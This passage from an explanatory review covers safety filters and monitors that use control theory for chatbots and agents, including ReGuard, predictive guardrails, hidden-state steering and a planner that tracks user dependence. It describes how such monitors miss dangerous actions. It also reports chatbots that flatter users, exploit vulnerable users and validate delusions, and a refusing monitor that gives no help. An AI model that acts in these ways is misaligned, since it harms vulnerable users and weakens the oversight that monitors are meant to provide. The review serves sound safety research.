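which is comfortably above zero, so the equation approves the reply. It will approve the next one for the same reason. After 20 such replies, the chance of having reached stage 3 is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the user had typed the same news into the chat, the equation would have treated it as a user action, assumed the worst and forbidden the first reply.

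Averaging also makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the designer gives failure a margin of −100 instead of −1, stage 3 has a value of −100, the average falls to −3.1, and the reply is no longer allowed. In a pure worst-case calculation, only the sign of the failure margin matters. The simplest fix is to assume the worst about observations too, which would restore the guarantee in the definition but make the AI even more cautious.

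Pandya and colleagues instead treat the user as part of the world and use an equation that averages over what the world does next, so the definition of the safe set no longer includes an opponent. They also work with a single best estimate of the real state. In a footnote, they say that allowing for several possible states would lead back to the worst-case version. Their approach is easier to compute and less likely to produce an AI too cautious to be useful, but it no longer guarantees protection for every user within a stated range.

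### Probabilities in place of an opponent

Other researchers have described the user with probabilities from the start, instead of treating the user as an opponent. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI systems whose main task is to support a person over a long time. In its example, an older adult misses a dose of medicine. The reason may be forgetfulness, confusion, side effects or a decision to refuse it. A reminder would help if the person forgot, but would be useless or intrusive if they had decided to refuse.

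They write the person's hidden state as $H_t$ and describe how it changes, and what the AI sees of it, with two random processes:

$$H_{t+1}\sim T_H(\cdot\mid H_t,\ a_t^{\text{AI}},\ a_t^{\text{user}},\ \Xi_t), \qquad O_{t+1}\sim \Omega(\cdot\mid H_{t+1},\ C_{t+1})$$

The symbol $\sim$ means "is drawn at random from". The next state depends on the present one, on what the AI and the person do, and on $\Xi_t$, which stands for everything else in the person's life. The observation $O$ depends on the new state and on the context $C$, because a fast heartbeat at rest means something different from a fast heartbeat on a staircase. The AI uses the evidence so far to calculate how probable each hidden state is, then predicts a spread of possible futures for each action it might take, including doing nothing.

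The AI may choose only from actions that pass tests such as consent, safety and reversibility. It narrows these to actions for which no alternative is better on every kind of benefit, then picks one using a rule the user approves. An action that fails a test stays excluded, however much it would increase engagement. This approach preserves Bajcsy and Fisac's separation of needs from values.

A probabilistic model can represent how likely a user's behaviour is, which the game can't. In the game, a rise from stage 3 is either within the assumed range or outside it, and a one-in-a-million chance within the range counts as much as a 50% chance. But probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, and they are hardest to estimate for unusual people. The chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its users would look acceptable on many measures that average across users. The worst-case approach protects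 such users, however rare they are, as long as the range includes their behaviour.

Bajcsy and Fisac also argue that a manipulator would want a model that predicts how a particular person will respond to each possible message. Their game requires only the set of things a person might plausibly do, not how likely each one is, and they think this makes it harder to exploit. The point is fair, though a list of ways in which someone could come to harm could still be of some use to a manipulator.

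Ding and colleagues require actions to be safe, but give no equation for working out when a later failure becomes unavoidable, which is the game's greatest strength. If "safe" means only that the next step won't cause harm, their AI would also wait until stage 3. They describe their model of the person as an organising idea that researchers must validate separately for each use.

Picano and Niyato combine the two approaches. They take several probabilistic models of the user and require a high chance of avoiding failure under the least favourable one:

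$$\min_{\theta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big[\text{no failure in the next } L \text{ turns}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Each $\theta$ is one model of the user, and $\delta$ is the risk the designer will tolerate. This keeps some of the game's caution without treating every conceivable event as certain, but it limits risk only over a fixed number of turns. With a horizon of eight turns and a tolerance of 5%, which are among the tested settings, a risk of 0.5% per turn is allowed because it adds up to 3.9%, even though the same risk adds up to 39% over 100 turns.

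### What any such model has to include

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, set out the minimum for a model of this kind. Each side needs an internal state, a rule for how the other side's output changes that state, and a rule for how the state produces what others can observe. In their example of a bored viewer, attention halves at each step and then increases by the quality of the video, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. With quality fixed at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, watch time first falls to 1, then gradually to 0.5 as attention declines to 1. A model that left out attention, the hidden state, would miss this second decline.

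In this example, anyone who knows the quality and the watch time can calculate the viewer's attention, if the formula is right. Dean and colleagues warn that a psychological state may be hard or impossible to observe, and that in some models no amount of data can determine it. Before relying on a formula for dependence, anyone using it would need to check whether dependence can be determined from the data.

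Some frameworks leave out the user state. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) also applies control theory to language models, but it treats the text in the model's context as the state of the interaction. That may be enough to control what a model writes, but it can't distinguish a dependent user from an independent one who types the same message.

A model meant for safety needs more than Dean and colleagues' minimum: it also needs a definition of harm, a description of what the user might do, and a criterion for when it is too late to act.

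| What the model has to include | Bajcsy and Fisac | Pandya and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How replies change the user | A rule the AI doesn't know | Part of how the world changes | Probabilities |
| What the AI knows about the user | A set of possible states | One best estimate | A probability for each state |
| What counts as harm | The AI's own assessment | Outcomes in the world | Several outcomes, with limits that benefits can't offset |
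| What the user does next | The worst case within a range | An average | A predicted spread |
| When it becomes too late | The safe set | The safe set | Not specified |
| Influences other than the AI | Observations | Part of how the world changes | A separate term |

All three also require knowledge of what a reply *causes*, which records of past conversations don't directly show. Ding and colleagues point out that people's motivation, health and earlier experiences affect both the support they get and how they fare afterwards. Suppose a chatbot gives protective replies mainly to users who are already getting worse. In the logs, those replies will often come just before a rise to stage 4, even if they help. A model trained on the logs would wrongly predict that protective replies cause harm at stage 3, and would remove that stage from the safe set.

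Ding and colleagues recommend randomised trials where possible, including trials that vary the support the same person gets from one occasion to the next. They also say high-risk systems must not experiment freely on people just to improve a model. Trials are therefore easiest at the early stages of dependence, but the staged example depends mostly on what happens at stage 3.

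## Guardrails that correct an action before harm becomes unavoidable

An AI that always made the most cautious move in the safety game would be nearly useless, like the chatbot that gives two ordinary replies and then only protective ones. A *safety filter* lets the AI do its task and overrides it only when its next action could make harm unavoidable. Engineers already use such filters on drones, legged robots and automated vehicles, and Bajcsy and Fisac propose extending them to chatbots and other AI systems that interact with people.

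### Monitor, fallback and intervention

A safety filter has three parts:

- The *fallback policy* aims only to avoid failure and ignores the task. For a car approaching stopped traffic, it would be full braking.
- The *monitor* estimates whether the fallback policy could still avoid failure after the action that the AI proposes. A negative number means that it could not.
- The *intervention rule* decides which action goes ahead. The simplest rule is a switch, which allows the proposed action if the monitor's number is positive and otherwise uses the fallback. A gentler rule searches for the smallest change that would let the action pass.

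Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about any filter built this way. Write $\Delta(z,a)$ for the monitor's number when the AI's internal state is $z$ and the proposed action is $a$, and $\pi^{\text{fb}}$ for the fallback policy. The theorem assumes that

$$\Delta\big(z_0,\ \pi^{\text{fb}}(z_0)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

at the start, meaning that the fallback could keep the user safe if it took over immediately. It concludes that the AI's internal state never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's task policy proposes and whatever the user does within the assumed range.

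At the first step, the fallback would work. If the AI proposes an action after which the fallback would still work, the filter allows it. If not, the filter uses the fallback, which keeps the user safe and can continue to do so. Either way, the fallback still works at the next step, where the same argument applies. The argument doesn't require proving anything about the chatbot itself, which could have been trained on thumbs-up ratings and learned to flatter users.

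The theorem holds for any fallback policy, but the filter has to intervene earlier if the policy is weak. With brakes half as strong, the car approaching the queue at 30 metres per second would need 150 metres to stop instead of 75, so the filter would have to take over twice as far from the queue.

An inaccurate monitor does more damage. Suppose the road is wet and the car can slow by only 5 metres per second every second, while the monitor's calculation uses 6. The filter allows full speed until 75 metres from the queue, but the car now needs 90, so it hits the queue at about 12 metres per second even though every action passed the check. The theorem's guarantee depends on the monitor correctly predicting whether the fallback will work, so it does not apply here. A monitor that underestimates the car's braking only makes the car slower than necessary.

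Whether a chatbot's fallback works depends on how the particular user reacts to it, just as braking on a wet road depends on friction. The user's reaction is much harder to measure.

### Training on outcomes

Pandya and colleagues built a filter of this kind called ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail". They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters, small by current standards, to read a text description of a situation and score each possible action. The filter uses the sign of the score to monitor actions and the highest-scoring action as the fallback. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator, from outcomes such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Most guardrails for language models instead learn from labels marking whether a text looks harmful.

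The score $Q$ follows the discounted safety equation:

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}\,Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

Here $s'$ and $z'$ are the next states of the world and the AI, $\ell$ is the margin from failure, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has a single solution and repeated updating converges to it, so standard reinforcement learning can find it. Pandya and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99.

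Discounting can make a monitor overlook slow harms. Suppose an action leads to $n$ steps with a safe margin of 2, followed by an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1. Under the equation, the action's score is $2-3\times0.99^{n}$, which becomes positive once $n$ passes 40. Even a perfectly trained monitor would then approve an action that makes failure unavoidable. This hardly matters on a short driving course, but it matters more in long conversations such as Allan Brooks's with ChatGPT, which lasted three weeks.

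### Driving and shopping

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two round obstacles. Every half second, a language model reads the car's position and its distances to the obstacles, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers added a second margin for reaching the end of the course, so ReGuard also learned to get there. In the results below, each system steered the whole way.

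| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| "Privileged" filter, given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted model trained on the privileged filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted model trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The researchers call the 44.4% system the realistic baseline because developers often use a language model to judge whether an action is safe. ReGuard's large lead over this baseline is good evidence for training on outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the trained model has to look ahead itself, because a short-sighted model outperformed ReGuard when trained on labels from a filter that had already looked ahead.

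Foresight became essential when the researchers used the systems as filters that intervened only when a monitor flagged an action. They paired the 81.9% model with a monitor that had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash on the next step. Success barely rose, because by the time the monitor flagged an action, it was often too late to recover.

On its own, that monitor (modelled on Meta's Llama Guard) responds to danger by refusing to act. It had the lowest failure rate in the comparison, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. A real car would keep moving at 10 metres per second with nobody steering. Refusal can be just as unhelpful in a conversation. If the child has already put the metal bowl in the microwave, a chatbot that declines to discuss popcorn doesn't tell the child to take the bowl out.

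ReGuard's monitor has a serious weakness. It approved 99% of the actions that the fallback could recover from, but it flagged only 56% of the actions that the fallback could not recover from and let the other 44% through. Optimistic errors of this kind void the theorem, so Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. They note that statistical tests after training could bound how often such a system fails.

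GPT-5 caught 92% of the unrecoverable actions but approved only 2% of the recoverable ones. That makes it a poor monitor, though it had little chance to reason in the test. All the language models compared date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

The shopping test is too small to separate the best systems. An agent had to bring the total of an online cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, although GPT-4o had no special training. GPT-4o also removed the most expensive items first. The untrained version of ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already be able to recover in situations common on the web. If so, special training would matter most in unusual situations.

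### Advising a driver who may not listen

The third test is closest to a chatbot, because the AI can only give advice. A larger Llama model plays the driver and makes every steering decision. Before each decision, the AI adviser can send the driver a message of fewer than 20 words. The ordinary version of the driver has no special instructions, while a second version follows advice only if it sounds very urgent and otherwise deliberately picks a different option.

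Writing sentences required a change to the method, since a language model trained only to maximise a safety score tends to drift into gibberish. The researchers therefore drew each word, or piece of a word, with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big\{\tfrac{1}{T}\big(Q_{\text{base}} + \beta\,Q\big)\Big\}$$

where $Q_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's score for that word, $Q$ is the safety score, $\beta$ sets how much safety counts, and $T$ controls randomness. The original model keeps the sentence readable while the safety score pushes it towards wording that works on the driver.

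ReGuard was tested both as a filter that responds only when the monitor flags the driver's intended move and as an adviser that gives advice before every move.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, when the monitor objects | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Ordinary | Untrained model, every move | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard, every move | 84.9% | 15.1% |
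| Heeds only urgent advice | None | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard, when the monitor objects | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | Untrained model, every move | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | ReGuard, every move | 53.3% | 46.5% |

As a filter, ReGuard raised success by 19 percentage points with the ordinary driver and by 15 with the stubborn one. The adviser did not have to work out what to say, because the researchers put the correct manoeuvre, calculated by the privileged filter, into its instructions. They also told it that the stubborn driver would listen only to urgent advice and would otherwise do the opposite. The test therefore measures when the adviser speaks and how it words the advice, so the gains are limited evidence that an AI can learn to keep people safe through words alone.

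Comparing ReGuard with the untrained adviser, which got the same help, gives a better estimate of what the safety training added. When both spoke before every move, the difference was 2.5 points with the ordinary driver and 10.4 with the stubborn one. Training mattered mainly when the adviser's wording made a difference. In one example, ReGuard persuaded the stubborn driver by stressing the danger of the obstacle and putting the safe option in capital letters.

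Most of the filter's benefit for the ordinary driver probably came from getting correct advice at all. The untrained adviser, which gave advice before every move, did better than ReGuard as a filter. This is consistent with the monitor missing many dangerous moves, although the two setups also differ in other ways.

The filter also has an advantage over a chatbot because it can detect which way the driver intends to steer and intervene before the driver commits. People rarely tell a chatbot what they are about to do with its reply. The child who asked about popcorn, for example, did not mention the bowl.

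A bigger problem is that the simulated driver reacts to the hundredth warning just as it did to the first. The filter intervened at 62% of decisions with the ordinary driver and at 72% with the stubborn one. A real person who heard an urgent warning at nearly three-quarters of their decisions would probably start to ignore it or switch it off. The adviser's score doesn't penalise exaggeration as long as the car stays on the track, so the adviser has no incentive to reserve urgency for real emergencies. The test includes the user's actions but omits the slower part of the feedback loop, in which advice changes how the user treats later advice.

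The simulator's timing is also unrealistic. Its driver takes in each message instantly, so the car moves only five metres between decisions. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 15-word warning takes six seconds, during which the car would cover 60 metres. A filter for real drivers would have to balance giving advice in time against giving enough detail to be useful. *Timing the Message* (2025) studies this trade-off.

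### Tests with real drivers

*Driver Assistant* (2025) is one of the few projects in which a language model has advised real people as they drove, in this case in a simulator. The model tried to persuade them to put aside distractions. Drivers generally found it easier to understand than warning alerts and did not feel lectured. The researchers say they need a larger sample. The system also did not work out when harm would become unavoidable, as a safety filter does.

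*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of a true safety filter on people. It put 83 people in a realistic racing simulator, with filters that corrected the steering and pedals directly instead of giving advice. Participants drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes with one of two filters or no help, then alone for another five.

One filter was the simple switch, which does nothing until the last possible moment and then takes over completely. The other picks the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

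$$Q(x,u)\ \ge\ \gamma\,V(x)$$

where $x$ is the state of the car, $u$ is the action and $V(x)$ is the present safety value. (This $\gamma$ has a different job from the one in ReGuard's equation.) The group set it to 0.7, so one action may use up at most 30% of the remaining safety value. If the value is 10, the next action must leave at least 7, and the one after that at least 4.9. The driver feels a series of small corrections as the danger grows.

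With the gradual filter, drivers had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. The switch was about as safe, but people using it felt less in control than they had when driving alone. Those using the gradual filter felt about as much in control as unassisted drivers and were the most satisfied of the three groups. The gradual filter intervened 30% of the time and the switch 20%, but the gradual filter's corrections were much smaller.

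This suggests that intervening as rarely as possible, the usual ideal for a safety filter, may be the wrong aim when a person is involved. A chatbot that switches abruptly from friendly conversation to warnings could provoke a similar reaction, but results from a racing game can't establish that.

In the last five minutes, unassisted drivers kept getting faster, while both groups that had used a filter slowed down once they lost it. The differences were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues worry that longer use could make drivers dependent on the filter and keep them from improving. If so, a filter that keeps people safe now could make them less able to stay safe without it, and a margin that measures only the distance to the next crash would not reflect that change.

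### Newer models and their forecasts

ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and none exists for most of what people discuss with chatbots. It also took 66 hours of training to learn a course with two obstacles, and it enforces a single definition of failure fixed in advance. One shortcut is to use a capable language model instead of a simulator to predict what will happen next. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail like this for agents that operate a computer, and concludes from an analysis of failures that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety rules they work from.

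*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortcut on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents did office-style digital tasks and simulated household chores either without forecasts, with an optional forecasting tool, or with a compulsory check that blocked risky actions and prompted the agent to revise them.

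Optional forecasts had little effect. GPT-5.6 Terra consulted the forecasting tool in a quarter of the digital tasks and none of the household ones. Compulsory checks raised all four models' safety scores on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but required about 6.3 times as much text processing. On household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models.

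The researchers then tampered with the forecasts given to one model, Qwen3.5-27B. When they inverted the forecasts completely, the safety score rose from 85 to 90, but the task completion score fell from 82 to 14, presumably because the check was now blocking most useful actions. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a guardrail's safety score means little without a measure of what the agent still gets done.

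Better forecasts of single actions didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment to see its immediate result, but violations still occurred later in the task. In a related test on recorded tasks, several models became much worse at spotting risky actions beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy held up.

ReGuard's training used real outcomes from the simulator, so these results don't count against it directly, but they do show what the shortcut leaves out. Bajcsy and Fisac's filter always has a fallback, and the monitor ensures that the fallback will still work. A guardrail that blocks an action and requests another has no such assurance, since by then every available action may lead to failure.

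### Steering the text itself

Some researchers apply the same mathematics to how a language model writes a reply. The model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal numbers, called hidden states, change with each token. These methods treat the hidden states as the state of the system and harmful text as the failure.

The version closest to ReGuard comes from Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. They define the margin as

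$$\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c(y_0,\dots,y_t)$$

where $c$ is the probability, according to a classifier trained on tweets, that the text so far is offensive. A small network learns to predict the lowest margin that the rest of the reply will reach. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the method makes a small change to the hidden state, chosen to raise it. It can therefore act several tokens before an offensive word appears. In tests on five open models, it detected unsafe replies earlier and more accurately than the methods it was compared with. However, Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to define failure and to judge success, so the results show that the method satisfies this classifier, which may differ from what readers would find offensive.

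BarrierSteer, the method in Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, uses a *control barrier function*. This is a function $b(h)$ of the hidden state $h$ that is positive where the text is safe and negative where it isn't. When the score turns negative, the method makes the smallest change to the model's next step $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla b(h)\cdot u\ \ge\ -\alpha\, b(h)$$

The left-hand side is roughly how much the score will rise. With a score of −4 and $\alpha=0.5$, the step has to raise the score by about 2. A formula gives the required step directly, so the correction takes very little time. The correction substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack designed to get harmful text out of a model.

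Control barrier functions come with a proof that a system that starts in the safe region stays there. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on whether the learned function correctly identifies what is unsafe. They train it on whole replies that each carry a single label. Like the inaccurate monitor, it can therefore misjudge individual words, because every token of a harmful reply counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Sure".

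Neither method models the user, and both stop at the end of the reply. The danger in the popcorn conversation began after that, in a kitchen that the hidden state does not represent. "Take a bowl" is neither offensive nor a response to an attack, so both methods would let it through. They are useful against replies that are harmful in themselves, and a developer could run them alongside a filter like ReGuard. But a chatbot could satisfy either method in every message while assuring Brooks for three weeks that his formula was real, unless somebody had already labelled that kind of agreement as unsafe.

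## Choosing replies by their effect on a user's dependence

Filters that check only the text can't prevent dependence either. Picano and Niyato instead apply a safety filter's central question, whether harm is still avoidable, to the relationship between user and chatbot. Their planner estimates how dependent the user has become and chooses what kind of reply a language model should write next.

### Five stages and five kinds of reply

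The planner uses the safety game's five stages, which run from using the chatbot as a tool (0) to emotional attachment (3) and displacement of human relationships (4). Picano and Niyato took these stages from Maeda and Buening's *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), which calls the gradual worsening "harm creep". Reaching stage 4 counts as harm for every user.

The planner has five strategies. Picano and Niyato assigned each one a usefulness score and a *pressure*, which pushes the user up the stages if it is positive and down if it is negative.

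| Strategy | What it includes | Pressure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | Acting human, keeping the user talking | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate neutrally | Agreement and flattery | +1 | 0.80 |
| Stay on task | Answering the request and nothing more | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge claims | Accepting feelings but questioning beliefs | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect to people | Admitting limitations, suggesting friends or professional help | −2 | 0.25 |

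After an on-task reply, a simulated user has a 6% chance of rising a stage of dependence and a 12.5% chance of falling one. These are the chances before adjustment for the user's profile, which describes how susceptible the user is and how readily they recover. A reinforcing reply makes a rise 7.4 times as likely. For the most susceptible users, the chance of rising is 1.6 times the standard figure.

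### Estimating the stage from messages

Small language models check each message for four cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the chatbot, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or lets it replace human relationships. No cue is conclusive, since people sometimes confide in a chatbot that they otherwise use as a tool. The planner therefore keeps a *belief*, which gives each stage $z$ a probability $b(z)$, and updates it after every message:

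$$b_{t+1}(z')\ \propto\ O(o_{t+1}\mid z')\ \sum_z P(z'\mid z,a_t)\,b_t(z)$$

The sum predicts which stage the last reply, $a_t$, has moved the user to. The term $O$ is the probability of seeing the new cues, $o_{t+1}$, at each stage. Suppose the prediction is an 80% chance of stage 2 and a 20% chance of stage 3, and the user then mentions skipping a friend's birthday to keep chatting. If such remarks appear in 10% of messages at stage 2 and 50% at stage 3, the probability of stage 3 rises to $0.10/0.18$, or 56%.

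The planner uses three candidate models of each user. Each candidate's parameters differ by up to 25% from the user's standard profile, and each uses a different language model to interpret the cues and keeps a separate estimate of the user's stage. The planner can therefore allow for uncertainty about both what a message reveals and how the user will react to the reply.

### Which replies pass the safety test

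A plan $\rho$ is a list of strategies for the next $k$ turns. The planner carries out only the first one, then plans again after the user's next message. To test a plan, it assumes that the chatbot will give protective replies from the end of the plan until turn eight. A strategy $a$ passes if

$$\max_{\rho\,:\,\rho_0=a}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big[\text{no stage 4 in the next 8 turns}\mid b^{\theta},\rho\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

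As before, $\theta$ is a candidate model and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk; $b^\theta$ is that model's belief. At least one plan that starts with $a$ must keep the probability of harm at or below $\delta$ under every model.

The planner can check this without listing every plan. Picano and Niyato assume that one strategy is always the most protective, so the safest way to continue after $a$ is to repeat that strategy, and the planner needs to test only that continuation.

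This means that planning further ahead doesn't make the test stricter in the simulations. The safest continuation is seven protective replies whether the plan covers two turns or seven, so the same first replies pass. The length of the plan affects only how the planner ranks them.

### Ranking the replies that pass

Each plan that passes the test gets a weight:

$$w(\rho)=\Pr[\text{no stage 4}]\times e^{\,\text{total usefulness}}$$

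This probability comes from the standard model of the user instead of the worst one. The planner adds up the weights of all the plans that start with the same strategy, then picks the strategy with the largest sum. Here is an example with two strategies, two turns and invented probabilities:

| Plan | Chance of avoiding harm | Total usefulness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce, then reinforce | Too low to pass | 2.0 | None |
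| Reinforce, then stay on task | 96% | 1.6 | 4.75 |
| Stay on task, then reinforce | 95.5% | 1.6 | 4.73 |
| Stay on task twice | 99% | 1.2 | 3.29 |

The planner stays on task even though the best single plan starts with reinforcement. It compares total weights, which are 8.02 for the plans that start on task and 4.75 for those that start with reinforcement, so it favours replies that leave several good continuations open.

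Adding up plans makes the result depend on how finely the designer divides the strategies. If the designer had listed four interchangeable versions of "stay on task", reinforcement would have won by 19.0 to 17.9, even though the user and the available replies were the same.

Five strategies give $5^k$ possible plans over $k$ turns, which is 25 for two turns and 78,125 for seven. Picano and Niyato added up all 78,125 weights to check their results, but twelve turns would require adding 244 million. They therefore trained a *generative flow network*, which builds a plan one strategy at a time and learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its weight. The probability that it starts with a given strategy then equals the share of the total weight held by plans that start with that strategy, so the planner can use five probabilities instead of adding up the weights of every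 plan.

For seven-turn plans with a 5% tolerance, the network chose the same reply as the full calculation in 93% of the cases tested. The safety test runs separately, so a network error can lead to a worse choice among the allowed replies but can't allow a reply that failed the test.

### Harm and usefulness together

Picano and Niyato tested each policy on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns. A conversation counted as harmful if the user ever reached stage 4. Usefulness is the average score of the chosen strategies. These are the results with a 5% tolerance for the planner:

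| Policy | Harm | Usefulness | Turns spent redirecting the user to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reinforce companionship | 99.83% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Imitation of deployed chatbots | 67.67% | 0.757 | 10.3% |
| Filter using only the latest message | 2.67% | 0.665 | 27.7% |
| Filter using the whole conversation | 3.33% | 0.675 | 20.9% |
| Planner, two turns | 2.67% | 0.670 | 18.4% |
| Planner, seven turns | 0.17% | 0.624 | Not reported |

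Most of the improvement comes from having any safeguard at all. The two-turn planner caused no less harm than the simple message filter and was barely more useful, though it redirected users less often. The seven-turn planner let only one of 600 conversations reach stage 4, compared with 16 for the two-turn planner. But a whole-conversation filter with a similar usefulness score (0.619) let through three, and the difference between one and three could easily be chance. Choosing the safest plan every time led to no harm, but usefulness fell to about 0.25.

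Both plan lengths allow the same replies, so the drop from 2.67% to 0.17% must come from the ranking. A two-turn plan assumes that six protective replies follow immediately, so even a risky start looks survivable. The weights for seven-turn plans include futures in which the chatbot keeps reinforcing the relationship, and these count against a risky start.

The safety test prevents much less harm without the ranking. A version that picked the most useful reply that passed the test led to harm in 6.33% of conversations at both plan lengths. This is above the 5% tolerance, but that tolerance covers only the next eight turns of a 30-turn conversation. In about a fifth of this version's turns, no reply passed the test.

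### When protective replies work poorly

In a second set of simulations, Picano and Niyato halved the pressure of redirection from −2 to −1, so it worked no better than challenging a claim. They also compared the planner with whole-conversation filters of about the same usefulness:

| Policy | Harm when redirection works well | Harm when it works poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, two turns | 2.67% | 2.67% |
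| Comparable filter | 3.33% | 17.83% |
| Planner, seven turns | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Comparable filter | 0.50% | 9.00% |

With a 20% tolerance and seven-turn plans, the gap was even larger, with the planner at 2.17% and the filter at 64%. This is the paper's best evidence for planning ahead.

The filter checks only the risk on the next turn, which can stay low while the total risk is high. Suppose a user is at stage 3 and the chatbot gives only protective replies from then on. If each reply has a 30% chance of moving the user down and a 1% chance of moving them up, the chance that they reach stage 4 before falling back is 1 in 31, or about 3%. If each reply instead has a 15% chance of moving them down and a 3% chance of moving them up, that chance rises to 3 in 18, or about 17%. A filter with a 5% limit on the next turn's risk would flag neither case. When protective replies work poorly, the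 chatbot has to keep the user from reaching stage 3.

### Borrowed numbers and simulated people

The harm rates are not forecasts for real users. At the standard rate, reinforcing replies would take someone from using a chatbot as a tool to giving up human relationships in about nine turns, if nothing pulled them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. Attachment in a given week is a different measure from reaching stage 4, but 67.67% is still far too high to describe ordinary use.

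Picano and Niyato's imitation of deployed chatbots reinforces or validates in 70% of its turns. They base this on Moore, Anthis and colleagues' *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages. But those logs came from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite's *INTIMA* (2025) also suggests that chatbots lean this way, since companionship-reinforcing replies were much more common than boundary-keeping ones in every model tested. The prompts targeted companionship, however, so this doesn't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use.

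Two other borrowed numbers measure the wrong thing. The 7.4 comes from Moore and colleagues' logs, where a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user did. The simulation needs the chatbot's effect on the user, but this figure measures the user's effect on the chatbot. The 12.5% chance of recovery is based on a persistence of about eight turns, for which Picano and Niyato cite *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The closest figure in that paper is nine messages, which is how long the chatbot's accumulated influence on users' delusional messages remained detectably correlated. This is weak evidence of how quickly someone recovers from dependence.

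The three candidate models don't protect against errors like these, because they all start from the same borrowed numbers and vary them by at most 25%. The planner also has approximate information about how the simulation works and how susceptible each user is, which gives it a big advantage over any real chatbot.

The users' messages are artificial too. A language model wrote 1,500 of them to calibrate the cues. Picano and Niyato checked how well the software read cues in 177 real messages to ChatGPT, but language models supplied the correct answers, and uncertain cases were left out. The check also couldn't show whether the software can track one person's dependence over time. They acknowledge that they still need to validate the model on long-term data from real users.

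The usefulness scores determine in advance how much usefulness is lost by choosing safer replies. Reinforcing companionship gets the top score whether the user wants comfort or help with a spreadsheet, while suggesting that a lonely person call a friend always gets the lowest. In the experiments with real people, flattery made users feel better understood but didn't improve the practical information they got. If Picano and Niyato had scored practical help instead, the seven-turn planner might not have lost any usefulness.

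### When redirection backfires

The planner's test relies on one strategy being the most protective for every user at every stage. In the simulations, that strategy is redirection, which includes admitting the chatbot's limitations. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* reports an objection from Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who think that reminding a lonely person that the chatbot isn't human could deepen their distress, while the same reminder may do less harm in a less emotional conversation. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible enough that a developer should test whether one strategy is always the most protective before relying on that assumption.

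If the candidate models included people who react badly to redirection, the planner would be cautious and might reject a reply that some other continuation could have made safe. The dangerous case is when none of the models includes such people. The planner would then approve risky replies because its models would predict that redirection will help the user later. A car's monitor can fail in the same way on a wet road if it assumes the brakes will stop the car in time.

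Maeda and Buening object more broadly that efforts to make a chatbot safer also make its personality more appealing, which encourages attachment, and that companies use these efforts to shift responsibility to users. They want outside monitoring and limits on the profits companies can make from attachment. A planner doesn't change those incentives, and its model of each user could be misused, a risk Bajcsy and Fisac raised about predictive models.

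### Whether the chatbot should steer people towards others

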